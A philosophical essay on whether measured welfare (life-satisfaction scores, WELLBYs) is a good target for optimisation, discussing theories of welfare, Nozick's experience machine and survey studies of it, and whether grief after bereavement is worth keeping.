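# The limits of measurable welfare as a target for optimisation

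## What it means to measure welfare and to optimise it

Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers use the word for what is ultimately good for someone, as distinct from money and other things people want as a means to something else. Statisticians usually measure it by asking people how they feel or how satisfied they are with their lives. By 2023, close to 90% of the countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Some economists and charities would choose policies by how much they raise the ratings people give in such surveys.

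Suppose a policy or a machine could raise measured welfare to its limit, so that everyone who rated their life from 0 to 10 answered 10. Hunger, untreated pain and loneliness would presumably be gone. Grief for the dead, longing for someone absent and the strain of attempting something difficult might be gone too, and it is much less clear whether that would be an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) recounts a similar problem that G. E. Moore posed in 1912. He compared a world that contains only pleasure with one that contains slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty, and he thought it absurd to prefer the first. Not everyone shares his reaction, and the disagreement starts with what welfare is.

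### Theories of welfare

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. This classification has become standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* offers a more expansive one.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasant experience is good for a person in itself and only unpleasant experience is bad. Pleasure includes contentment, relief and tranquillity as well as bodily enjoyment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* lists grief and sorrow among the displeasures. For Jeremy Bentham, the worth of an experience depended on its intensity and duration. Gregory (2015), in *Hedonism*, gives several reasons to take the view seriously. It explains why torture, depression and headaches are bad for people, and why cars and numbers have no welfare at all. It also fits the thought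 that nothing can make a person's life better or worse without their noticing. In one example, a man on the other side of the world, long out of contact with his sibling, breaks his arm, hears that he is dying of cancer and then learns that his doctors can cure it, all in one day. It would be strange to say that his sibling's welfare rose and fell with each event. Critics of hedonism ask whether a soul awaiting birth should choose eighty years of fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster, faintly pleasant and as long as one likes. By Bentham's measure, a long enough oyster life is better, yet many people would still choose to be human. A more famous objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience its user wants.

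Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The desire must actually be fulfilled, because someone who wants to have climbed Everest does not want merely to believe they have. The view suited economists, because people's choices reveal their preferences, whereas pleasure and pain are private and hard to compare. But it is hard to decide which desires count. Parfit imagined strongly wanting a sick stranger to recover, and never meeting the stranger again. If the stranger does recover, it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better. He also imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure, costs nothing and never runs out. The addict wakes every morning with an overwhelming desire for the drug and satisfies it at once, so total desire satisfaction rises daily, yet the addict seems to have gained nothing. Parfit's remedy was to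 count only global desires, which concern one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole, such as most people's desire not to live as addicts.

Even a global desire can have a worthless object. John Rawls described a man who makes no mistake of fact or logic and still wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. James Griffin, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (1998), suggests that fulfilling a desire can enhance a life only if the desire rests on a proper appreciation of its object. If so, the nature of the object matters much more than the mere fact of wanting it.

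That thought leads towards objective-list theories, on which certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, moral goodness, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and his bad things include betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. Perfectionists say that each good on the list develops human nature. Other objective-list theorists rely on considered judgement alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that hedonists and desire theorists have no firmer basis for their views. The charge of élitism is harder to answer, since it seems high-handed to tell someone that knowledge they neither want nor enjoy has improved their life. Parfit closed by suggesting that perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge, mutual love and the rest while strongly wanting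 these things, and that either half has little or no value without the other.

A fourth candidate is that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it is satisfied with it. Social scientists and much of the public favour this view, but philosophers have barely discussed it. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that it is the same as the global desire theory. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) gives the reasoning, which is that being satisfied with one's life means finding that it achieves one's overall desires about it. The same work reports an objection that Plant calls automaximisation. If people choose the standard that their lives have to meet, they can make their lives go as well as possible by wanting only what is trivially easy to get, such as having hair. A further problem is that dogs presumably have no desires about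 their lives as a whole, yet their lives can go well or badly.

### Freud's refusal

Parfit took from Griffin an example of someone preferring a less pleasant state of mind. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkilling drugs because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Euphoria is more pleasant, as Parfit grants, so anyone who ranks mental states by how they feel must say that Freud chose the worse one. Parfit's "preference-hedonist" would say he chose the better one, because this view ranks mental states by how much the person wants to be in them.

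Freud accepted aspirin and the occasional hot-water bottle but nothing stronger, according to Psychotherapy Networker's *Life, Death, and a Good Cigar*. Then, on 21 September 1939, he asked his physician for a sedative, and Time's *The Last Days of Freud* quotes his reason: "It is only torture now and it has no longer any sense." He died two days later. The request still fits the example, because Freud had endured the pain to keep a clear head and in the end saw no sense in enduring it. So the case gives no value to the pain itself, and a drug that dulled the pain while sparing his intellect would presumably have suited him very well. A hedonist can also reply that Freud misjudged his own good, or that he knowingly gave up some welfare for the sake of his work. Grief is a harder case, because it is not obvious that people endure its pain for the sake of something else.

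### Targets, measures and optimisers

A target is what someone is trying to bring about, such as the welfare of a population. A measure is a quantity they can observe, such as an average survey answer, and a measure that stands in for the target is a proxy. An optimiser is anything that selects the option that yields the most of some quantity, such as a minister with a ranked list of programmes or software that searches through millions of possibilities. That quantity is nearly always the proxy, since nobody can rank options by something they can't observe.

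The usual proxies for welfare are life satisfaction, a person's own rating of their life as a whole, and momentary mood, which researchers call affect. The OECD's guidelines recommend asking about affect over a short period, such as the past 24 hours, because the answers are then most accurate. The Happier Lives Institute pairs affect with hedonism and life satisfaction with the global desire theory. Mostly the same things are good for people by either measure, but a high income raises satisfaction more than mood, so the choice of measure is partly a choice of theory. No single survey question corresponds to an objective list. The OECD treats people's feelings and evaluations as one component of wellbeing, alongside health, income, knowledge, safety and social connections.

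One point of life satisfaction, on the scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year makes a WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, the unit that the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* describes. Raising a thousand people from 6 to 7 for a year yields 1,000 WELLBYs. Raising a hundred people by two points for five years yields the same number, before any discount for later years. What Works Centre for Wellbeing (2020) sets out the classical utilitarian way of adding up: every person counts equally, every point on the scale counts equally, and the value of a lifetime is the sum of its yearly scores with future years discounted. If s(i,t) is the score of person i in year t, and d(t) is the discount factor for that year, the total is

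W = Σᵢ Σₜ d(t) · s(i,t)

For a fixed population with fixed lifespans, W is largest when every score is 10, as in the imaginary world of universal tens. Actual uses of the WELLBY are far more modest. LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making* describes researchers who want to help British officials compare projects in WELLBYs, and HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* explains where, when and how measuring wellbeing may contribute to policy appraisal. An official can use the unit to compare two programmes without trying to maximise the total.

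### Three different programmes

Maximising pleasure, maximising a wellbeing score and ending suffering are different aims, though they are easily confused because their supporters agree about a great deal. Maximising pleasure means seeking the greatest total balance of pleasure over pain. It allows suffering that leads to enough later pleasure to outweigh it, and it has no natural stopping point. Maximising a wellbeing score has an end point, the maximum score of 10, and favours anything that raises the scores people report, including a change in what they expect of life. Abolitionism about suffering is the proposal to end all involuntary suffering, chiefly by changing the biology that produces it. Taken strictly, that aim would be achieved once involuntary suffering ended, even if nobody felt much joy.

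The three would give Freud different advice. Someone maximising pleasure would urge him to take the drugs, unless he enjoyed thinking enough to outweigh the pain. Someone maximising the score would need to know how he would rate his life with and without the drugs, and he might well have rated it higher without them. An abolitionist would leave the choice to him, because suffering that a person chooses is not involuntary, and would work on a better painkiller.

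A theory of welfare does not settle which of these programmes to adopt, or whether to adopt any. The Happier Lives Institute separates the theory of welfare from the questions of whether welfare is the only thing good in itself and whether people ought always to maximise it. A hedonist can think that promises or rights limit what people may do to make others happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold a highly élitist view of the good life and also accept a strict liberal ban on imposing it.

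### How an unpleasant state can matter

The pain of a bite is bad in itself, but it may teach the person to be careful and so spare them something worse. Hedonists can value such pain for its effects, but they have no reason to keep it if a painless warning would work as well.

An unpleasant state might instead have constitutive value, meaning that it is part of something good. The exhaustion of a long climb is arguably part of the achievement, since reaching the top without effort would not be an achievement. Parfit's compromise theory allows for this, because he denied that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. If he was right, a whole could be worse without a part that is bad by itself. However, his examples all concern things that people want and enjoy, so extending the idea to painful parts needs a separate argument.

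Emotions can also fit their objects. Danger merits fear and wrongdoing merits remorse, whether or not the feeling is useful. Philosophers since Franz Brentano have explained goodness in terms of fit, saying that a good thing is one that it is fitting to value. If a friend is worth valuing, it seems natural that the friend's death merits sorrow. But a fitting emotion may still be bad for the person who has it. For example, we can agree that a culprit's remorse fits the crime and still want it to ease for the culprit's sake.

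Finally, the unpleasant state may be only a sign of something good. A medical test result that shows a patient is healthy neither causes the health nor forms part of it. Similarly, sore muscles can be a sign of useful exercise, and a painkiller that removes the soreness doesn't undo the exercise. People who would refuse to give up their grief because it shows how much they loved someone may mean only that grief is a sign of love, in which case the love would remain without the grief. But if they mean that grieving is part of loving, an optimiser that removed the grief would also remove some of the love.

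### Good for a person, and good

Being valuable is different from making someone better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain called John who is in good health. His health is good for him, but one may still deny that it is good that he has it. Conversely, a world containing only a Vermeer painting would, on one natural view, contain beauty, although nobody would be there to benefit. A gift to charity can also be morally good and leave the giver no better off.

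Welfarists hold that welfare is the only ultimate value. Gregory notes that hedonism about wellbeing amounts to hedonism about all value only if we also accept the controversial assumption that all and only wellbeing has value. A hedonist about welfare who rejects this assumption can still regret the world of universal tens, because truth, love or fitting sorrow might be missing from it even if its people were as well off as people can be. Such a hedonist could agree with Moore, who was comparing the value of whole worlds.

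Doubts about that world can therefore concern the target, the measure or the strength of the optimisation. The first doubt is whether felt welfare is the right thing to aim at. The second is whether the available measures capture it. The third is what strong optimisation does to a slightly inaccurate measure, since measures tend to stop tracking their targets once someone optimises them (Goodhart's law). Resolving one of these doubts does not resolve the others. A convinced hedonist, who sees nothing to regret in a world without grief, has as much reason as anyone to worry that the people answering 10 do not feel well.

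## Whether felt happiness is all that matters: the experience machine

Suppose the people who answer 10 really do feel wonderful, because someone has learned to measure feelings without error and raise them as high as possible. A hedonist would want nothing more for them, but Robert Nozick devised the experience machine to show that most people would. For decades, philosophers treated it as a decisive refutation of hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, ethics textbooks routinely presented hedonism as false because of it, until experiments in the 2010s raised doubts about what the case proves.

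### Nozick's case

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who can stimulate someone's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, comes out briefly to pick the next two, and believes while she is inside that everything is really happening. Other people can also plug in, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug in for life, and he expected them to refuse.

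Nozick gave three reasons for refusing. People want to do certain things, and often they want the experience of doing something only because they want to do it. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. The machine also confines its users to a world that other people made up, and many people want to stay open to something deeper. Nozick then imagined further machines to meet these objections. A transformation machine would turn its users into whatever sort of person they liked, and a result machine would produce any effect on the world that they would have produced themselves. He found these machines disturbing too, because they would live people's lives for them.

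In 1989 Nozick revised the case. Users now enter for the rest of their lives and forget that they chose to, and friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. He also made the question more exact by asking whether life in the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, points out that readers often miss this. Her students object that the machine might be a good option for a homeless orphan with little hope of anything better. They may be right, but this does not defend hedonism, because an opponent of hedonism can agree that life in the machine is better than many real lives and needs to show only that it is not the best.

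Nozick's other example in 1989 involves no technology. In it, a parent considers wishing for a daughter a very satisfying life based on deceptions she will never detect. The critics who praise her art laugh at it in private, her husband has secret affairs and her children detest her. Few parents would call this a wonderful life, however happy it felt to her.

### The argument in steps

Nozick never set his argument out formally. Hawkins reconstructs it in two premises, and a slightly longer version makes its weak points easier to find:

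1. If hedonism is true, no life is better for a person than a life in the machine.
2. Most people who understood the offer would refuse it.
3. They would refuse because they judge that something besides how a life feels makes it better for the person living it.
4. The best explanation of this judgement is that it is correct.
5. Therefore something besides felt experience is good for people, and hedonism is false.

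If the argument works, it refutes hedonism and every other form of what Hawkins calls "experientialism", the view that only mental states are good or bad for a person in themselves. Freud's refusal of painkillers that dulled his thoughts is a problem for people who rank mental states by their pleasantness, but an experientialist can side with Freud because clear thought is a mental state too. That reply doesn't work against Nozick's case. A government that perfectly measured people's sense of meaning, and maximised that instead of pleasure, could in principle achieve its aim by putting everyone in tanks.

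Few philosophers dispute the first premise. Hawkins argues that a real life could at most match the pleasure of a life in the machine, and that the machine would be far more dependable. Most of the dispute concerns what people would choose, why, and whether their choice is evidence of anything.

### How many people refuse

Most people in the published surveys refuse to enter the machine, though not by the margin Nozick expected. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed first-year students in two marketing and two philosophy classes, with one of seven scenarios on each sheet. Of the 79 students who received Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (about 84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, used a shorter version, and 71% refused. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked 140 online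 workers in the United States whether accepting a place in a machine would be the best thing for them to do for themselves, and 58% said no. Classroom results vary even more. The Niskanen Center's *Choosing the Experience Machine* describes a class in which all but one student wanted to enter for life.

Some people who refuse to enter the machine have not accepted the terms of the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was true of 34% of the students who refused in Weijers's first survey, some of whom worried that the machine would break. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which is a moral reason and is little evidence about their own welfare. Weijers attributed a further 10% of refusals to overactive imagination, because these students called the machine scary or unnatural. That seems unfair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's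 own reasons for staying out. Philosophical training doesn't help much. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

### Status quo bias

A more serious worry is that people simply prefer to keep the life they have. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested for this bias by reversing Nozick's case. In his version, a stranger tells you that, because of a mistake, an experience machine has produced your whole life so far. You can stay connected or return to reality.

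De Brigard gave versions of this story to groups of 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% wanted to return to real life when the story did not describe it. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13% wanted to return. When it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half preferred to stay in the machine. If people cared above all about contact with reality, most of them should have left. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they know, whether it is real or virtual, so refusing Nozick's offer is no evidence that they value reality. He still held this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he added risk aversion as another possible cause.

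These results are weak evidence. In groups of 24, the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. Hawkins notes that the life in De Brigard's machine is an ordinary one with good and bad parts, so De Brigard's students were not comparing reality with the most pleasant life possible. If status quo bias is at work, it now favours staying in the machine, and answers biased that way cannot correct answers biased towards reality. Basil Smith also pointed out that anyone who unplugs loses everyone they have ever known. Reluctance to unplug may therefore come from loyalty rather than inertia.

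Weijers followed up Smith's suggestion in his 2018 survey. He told 101 other online workers that all their family, friends and dependants had already moved into their own machines and would never be in contact with them again. The machine would supply enhanced versions of these people. In this version, 68% said that plugging in would be best, compared with 42% in the original. Existing relationships therefore seem to account for much of the resistance to plugging in. This is awkward for hedonists, because the simulated relationships would feel at least as good as the real ones in both versions. Respondents who stayed out for the sake of their actual friends cared about something the machine could not give them, even if it was narrower than "contact with reality".

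The most careful attempt to remove the bias is a story in Weijers's first study. Boris, a stranger, learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Respondents had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else and assuming that the machines work perfectly. A narrow majority, 54.5%, chose the machine. Later accounts give the sample as 82, but a note in Weijers's article implies 77. Only 77 fits the result, since 42 out of 77 is 54.5% and no whole number of respondents out of 82 gives that percentage.

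The share in favour of the machine rose by about 40 percentage points from Nozick's version to this one. Weijers changed the story in stages. Removing irrelevant details added about 16 points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and giving Boris a life divided equally between machine and reality added another 12. Status quo bias is therefore real, but the last change, which targets it most directly, explains less than a third of the rise. Weijers concludes only that his version gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

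### Rowland's reply

In Weijers's story the machine is vastly more enjoyable than reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that this makes the story a poor test of hedonism. Someone can think that living in reality is good for Boris in itself, but that a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. Rowland calls this position pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, and it fits the 54.5% as well as hedonism does. Rowland also cites De Brigard's results as support, because many more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. That comparison is less helpful, since a hedonist would expect the same difference. The students who chose reality for Boris are better evidence, because if only pleasure is good for people, more than two-fifths of Weijers's respondents made a serious mistake about a simple choice.

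Rowland therefore made the two lives equal. In the new version, half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and half in reality, and he will be equally happy for the same length of time whichever life he picks. Of 81 online workers, 73 said he should choose the real life. Eight chose the machine, and seven of their explanations suggested that they had chosen it by mistake or believed it would be safer or more pleasant after all.

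The survey gave respondents no way to say that the two lives are equally good, which is the answer hedonism requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this fault severe. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference would have split roughly evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself. Rowland's reply seems enough to show that few respondents were indifferent.

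It is less clear how much they valued reality. When two lives are equally happy, choosing the real one means giving up no happiness, so anyone who suspects even slightly that reality matters has a reason to choose it. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. Ninety per cent of people could choose the real life even if almost everyone valued reality very little. Together, the surveys suggest that many people think contact with reality is good for a person, and that a good number of them would give it up for a large enough increase in enjoyment.

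### From refusing to something being good

Someone who accepts every detail of the story may still refuse to enter the machine for reasons unrelated to her own good. Hawkins says that she would stay out because inside she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and she would want to know this whether or not knowing was good for her. A hedonist can accept that people have such desires and act on them, since hedonism about welfare is a theory of what is good for people and can be true even if they don't always choose it. An opponent of hedonism who wants to set these refusals aside would have to say which desires concern a person's own welfare, and that already requires a theory of welfare.

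Roger Crisp avoided the difficulty with an example in which nobody chooses whether to enter the machine. In Hawkins's version, Molly has a splendid life in the real world, while scientists connect her twin, Polly, to a machine at birth and give her experiences identical to Molly's for a hundred years. Hedonists have to say the twins' lives are equally good. Anyone who thinks Molly's is better has rejected hedonism, without having to imagine giving up their own family or trusting a machine not to break.

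Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, suspect that people prefer Molly's life on moral grounds, because she contributes something to the world and Polly does not. We can test this by imagining Molly as a recluse who studies mosses for pleasure and never tells anyone what she finds. Her life still seems to contain something that Polly's lacks, because she knows about mosses and Polly has only seemed to look at them. Some people will feel that this makes no difference to how well the twins' lives went, but it is hard to accuse those who feel it does of confusing welfare with usefulness.

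The fact that people value something doesn't show that it is valuable. Most people value wealth, but a person who ignores it isn't necessarily making a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is worth caring about. Hedonists have other explanations. Matthew Silverstein suggests that pleasure shapes all our desires, even those that seem to have other objects, so that a person who refuses the machine is still ultimately moved by pleasure. He doesn't have the evidence this psychological claim needs. Even if it were true, the origin of a desire would not show that its object is worthless. For example, a child may come to love music because her lessons were fun, and still be right that the music is good.

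So the argument from refusal is weaker than the textbooks made it seem, and the comparison of twins is stronger. The comparison does not prove hedonism false, but a hedonist can keep the theory only by rejecting the intuition.

### Bramble's defence of hedonism

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, thinks hedonists need not give up so much. He starts from the experience requirement, the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. For people who don't find this obvious, he offers an argument about death. If fame or a fulfilled desire could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it could benefit her after she died. But Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became enormously successful after their deaths, and nobody thinks their lives were fortunate after all. He concludes that nothing can benefit people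 without affecting their experiences.

This is a good objection to theories on which a fulfilled desire is good for someone who never learns of it. It is weaker against the view that knowledge is good for people. Dead people don't know anything, so someone who values knowledge can agree with Bramble about Van Gogh and still hold that Polly is missing something. The same is true of someone who values doing things. Bramble asks why it should matter whether a person is alive if benefits need not affect experience. The answer may be that only living people know and act.

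His reply about the machine itself is more surprising because he rejects the argument's first premise, suggesting that life in the machine might not be the most pleasant life. Over the years, people who only pretend to love someone are impatient at the wrong moments and miss chances to comfort or amuse her, so her life feels worse even if she never suspects anything. The greatest pleasures of love may therefore require real love, which a machine containing no other people could not supply. He replies similarly to the case of the deceived parent, spouse or businessman, whose family could hardly fake affection perfectly for decades.

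The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this changes the story, since Nozick's machine can by definition produce the experience of loving and being loved. Bramble anticipates the objection. He says that if the machine could do this, plugging in would be best, and that we shouldn't trust our feeling to the contrary because we have no idea how such a machine would work. He prefers to test our intuitions with a machine that calculates exactly what you would experience if you stayed in reality and then gives you those experiences. Bramble thinks plugging into it would make you no worse off, although he accepts that not everyone will agree. Rowland's respondents faced a fairly similar choice on Boris's behalf and overwhelmingly chose reality.

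Bramble may still be right that love feels different when it is real. If so, someone trying to maximise felt happiness would have a strong reason to leave real families and friendships intact, but only until someone found another way to produce the same feelings.

He also denies that a hedonist must add pleasures up. On his view, a pleasure that merely repeats an earlier one adds nothing in itself to the value of a life, so a lifetime of identical bodily pleasures isn't a good life, however long it lasts. Nozick pointed out that most people would prefer a life that becomes steadily happier to one that becomes steadily less happy, even if the total happiness were the same. The WELLBY total doesn't reflect this preference, and because it discounts later years it would, if anything, favour the life that gets worse. So even someone who cares only about feelings and can measure them perfectly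 might have good reason not to maximise their sum.

### Which goods the case supports

Contact with reality has the most support, though the phrase covers at least two things. Hawkins distinguishes the value of facts from the value of knowing them. Suppose Polly wants to visit Japan, and the machine makes her believe she has. A desire theorist thinks her life is worse because her desire is unfulfilled, while someone who values only knowledge thinks it is worse because she is wrong about where she has been. They disagree about a woman whose wish comes true without her ever finding out, because only the desire theorist thinks she has gained something.

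The experience machine does not clearly favour a desire theory, although many philosophers took it as a reason to adopt one. Some people want to plug in, and a desire theory seems to imply that the machine would be good for them. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, therefore questions whether desire theories escape the problem. Nozick held that a connection to reality matters whether or not people want it, and that people want it because it matters. His position is therefore closer to an objective list theory than to a desire theory.

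The case that doing things and being a certain sort of person matter rests more on Nozick's descriptions than on the surveys. In Weijers's 2011 version of the Boris story, people in the machine still made their own decisions, and just over 60% of 124 students thought Boris should connect. In the later version, where people only seemed to decide, 54.5% thought so. The gap is small and the students were different, so this is weak evidence that people value acting for themselves. Why real achievement might be worth more than the feeling of it is a separate question that depends partly on the value of difficulty.

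None of this supports keeping any particular kind of pain. Nozick's machine can supply sorrow to anyone who asks for it, and in the stories that Weijers and Rowland used, people in the machine still feel grief and struggle towards their goals. They lack a real person to grieve for and a real goal to reach. Someone could live entirely in the real world, know the truth about it, act freely, love other people and never feel sad. The experience machine gives no reason to think that this person is missing anything.

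Hindriks and Douven came closer to the question by replacing the machine with a pill. The experience pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so those who take it keep their friends, their work and their knowledge of what is going on. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. They also offered a pill that improves overall functioning, but its appeal would not be evidence for hedonism, because someone who functions better can also do more. People who take the experience pill give up only the fit between their feelings and their circumstances. Nozick thought this fit mattered too, and wrote in 1989 that people want their important emotions to be fitting, and want to be profoundly moved by tragedy as well as to be happy. About half of the people in this experiment were willing to give up that fit, although they were offered general pleasure rather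 than the chance to feel nothing when a friend dies.

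## Grief: whether a painful response to loss is worth keeping

Two men lose their wives in the same week, after equally happy marriages. One rates his life at 3 out of 10 for six months, 5 for the next six and 8 for the following year. The other rates his at 8 throughout. Over the two years, the first man's total is 3 × ½ + 5 × ½ + 8 × 1 = 12 WELLBYs, 4 fewer than the second man's 16.

He may not be better off by that much, or at all. If back pain had lowered the first man's rating by two points for two years, he would also have lost 4 WELLBYs, and nobody would hesitate to cure his back, though many people would hesitate to cure his grief. They might think the grief will do him some good later, is part of loving his wife, fits what has happened to him, or is only a sign of how much he loved her. Some of these reasons don't support keeping the pain.

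### How people react to a death

*Love and Death* (Moller 2007) begins with research on people who have lost a husband or wife. The psychologist George Bonanno and his colleagues found that many bereaved people, and sometimes most, grieve only briefly and soon function about as well as before. Psychologists call this resilience. In another study, nearly half of the participants did not show even mild depression after their loss. A third study compared widowed people with a control group over thirty months and found a significant effect on depression and other symptoms only at two months. About one bereaved spouse in ten became much happier. Researchers who had also interviewed people before the death found that many of those in deep distress several months afterwards had been deeply unhappy all along.

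Moller grants that bereavement devastates many people and that some never recover. The risk of dying also rises sharply after a spouse's death, but it rises about as much for men whose wives are hospitalised with a hip injury, so the cause may be practical dependence more than sorrow. He also mentions that some people report grieving for a long time, and that these reports have little connection with their happiness scores. This complicates the comparison of the two widowers, because the second man might answer 8 and still be grieving. His 8 might also mean that he now expects less of life, which is a general problem with such surveys.

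The psychologists Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar have since disputed how common resilience is. They argue that the share of people who count as resilient depends on the statistical model and the outcome researchers choose, since a widow's satisfaction with life may recover while her mood or health does not. If they are right, resilience is less common than Bonanno claims. But Moller's argument requires only that some people recover quickly, and he says his conclusion would stand even if intense distress usually lasted a few years.

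### Whether quick recovery shows a lack of love

For anyone who wants to raise wellbeing scores, resilience is simply good. Moller connects this reaction with a view he calls the Adaptive Theory, on which the best reaction to a loss is whichever one most promotes the interests of the person who suffered it. If distress is against people's interests, and those who feel little of it suffer no harm later, the theory implies that it is best to grieve very little. That conclusion depends on what a person's interests are. An objective-list theorist could count understanding one's own situation among them, accept the Adaptive Theory and still think the second widower worse off.

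Most people are not so pleased to hear that a bereaved person has recovered quickly, and observers tend to like bereaved people better when they show more grief. If a man recovers quickly from his wife's death, people naturally suspect that he never loved her very much. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that caring about something involves making oneself vulnerable to its loss. A husband would sound very strange if he told his wife that she was the light of his life but that he would be fine a few months after her death.

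Moller thinks the suspicion is unfounded. The second man may have made great sacrifices for his wife and suffered whenever she was ill, and that is better evidence of his love than anything he feels after she dies. People also recover quickly from other losses they plainly care about. Academics who fail to get tenure expect to be miserable for years, but within months most are about as happy as before. Some persuade themselves that departmental politics was to blame, and everyone gets used to the new situation. These processes begin after the loss, so they aren't evidence of how much someone cared before it. *Grief and Recovery* (Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder 2017) adds evidence from a project that followed roughly 1,500 married people for nearly ten years. When some of them died, the researchers interviewed the surviving spouses and found that the resilient ones had had marriages much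 like everyone else's.

Grief is therefore an unreliable sign of love, and even a reliable sign would give little reason to keep the pain.

Aaron Smuts accepts that the love was real, but thinks that the bereaved recover because they stop caring about the person who died. On his view, the second widower has lost his wife and then his love for her. In *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, Cholbi (2018) cites Smuts's claim that resilience is regrettable because it represents a "death of self", and has reservations about the claim if Smuts means it literally. Pain can also fade for other reasons. Bonanno interviewed a resilient mother, Karen, who does not seem to have stopped caring about her daughter Claire, who died in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Karen could call up endless memories of Claire's childhood and of walking the dogs together, and they made her feel that Claire was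 still with her.

### Importance to other people

Moller thinks a quick recovery from loss is regrettable because it suggests that the person who died may not have been important to the survivor. A baseball player is important to his team if the team falls apart without him. If nobody would notice his absence for a year, or if the manager could easily find someone as good, he was never as important as he thought. Most people hope to be important in this way to the person they marry. If a man carries on happily after his wife dies, and especially if he soon remarries, it seems that she was not. In a 1976 study, the median time to remarriage was 1.7 years among white widowers and 3.5 years among white widows. Moller does not think that a second wife replaces the first in every respect, but he worries that people need a companion and a lover, and that someone else can usually fill these roles.

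The wife has reason for regret here, as does anyone who imagines their own death and its effect on those they love. The argument does not imply that the widower is worse off. No survey of his wellbeing, however accurate, could measure such a loss.

Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder reply that Moller has taken his idea of importance from organisations. A team exists to win games, so a player matters to it only by helping it win. People want to live well, but they also care about what sort of people they are. A wife may have given her husband his love of modern dance, or led him to question beliefs he had always taken for granted. If so, she made a great difference to his life, and his recovery doesn't undo it. They also think it unsurprising that more than one person could make him happy, since people who separate often go on to equally good relationships. If the marriage was good, he loved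 her for her particular qualities, without ranking her against other women. Similarly, a parent can be enchanted by a baby's smile while knowing that countless other babies smile just as well.

This reply seems right about whether she was important at all. It leaves her without the kind of importance Moller described, and some people do want to be needed. But even they have no strong reason to want the survivor to be in pain. They want to have made a large difference, and a widower whose life changed completely but who suffered very little would also be evidence of that.

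### Taking in a loss

Moller's other argument concerns the survivor. People can know about a death without having taken it in, and taking it in usually involves feeling something. He suggests that emotions are part of how people perceive value. Some patients who no longer feel emotions normally do badly at simple games of chance because losing has stopped seeming bad to them. Psychopaths can reason normally and still fail to grasp that their victims matter. A widower who feels far too little for what he has lost also fails to see his situation as it is. Moller describes resilience as a useful kind of blindness.

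One might object that grief only adds a second bad thing to the death. Moller answers that pleasant delusions are often undesirable, and that this one hides from people how great a good they have lost. Like Nozick, he values contact with reality over pleasant feelings. But the second widower has no false beliefs. He knows that his wife is dead and that he loved her, and only his feelings are out of proportion. If he is missing something, it is a fitting emotion, which on Moller's account also has constitutive value because it is part of understanding what has happened.

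It is harder to say how long the feeling should last. The patients and the psychopaths lack certain emotions altogether, so their cases are evidence for feeling something, but not for feeling it for years. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder point out that a short period of intense sadness may give someone deep and lasting insight into a loss. People who stop weeping after two months don't lose that understanding. This is a good defence of ordinary resilience, but it does not cover the second widower if his unbroken 8 means he felt no sadness at all. The two philosophers set such cases aside and allow that someone who never grieves may fail to appreciate the loss.

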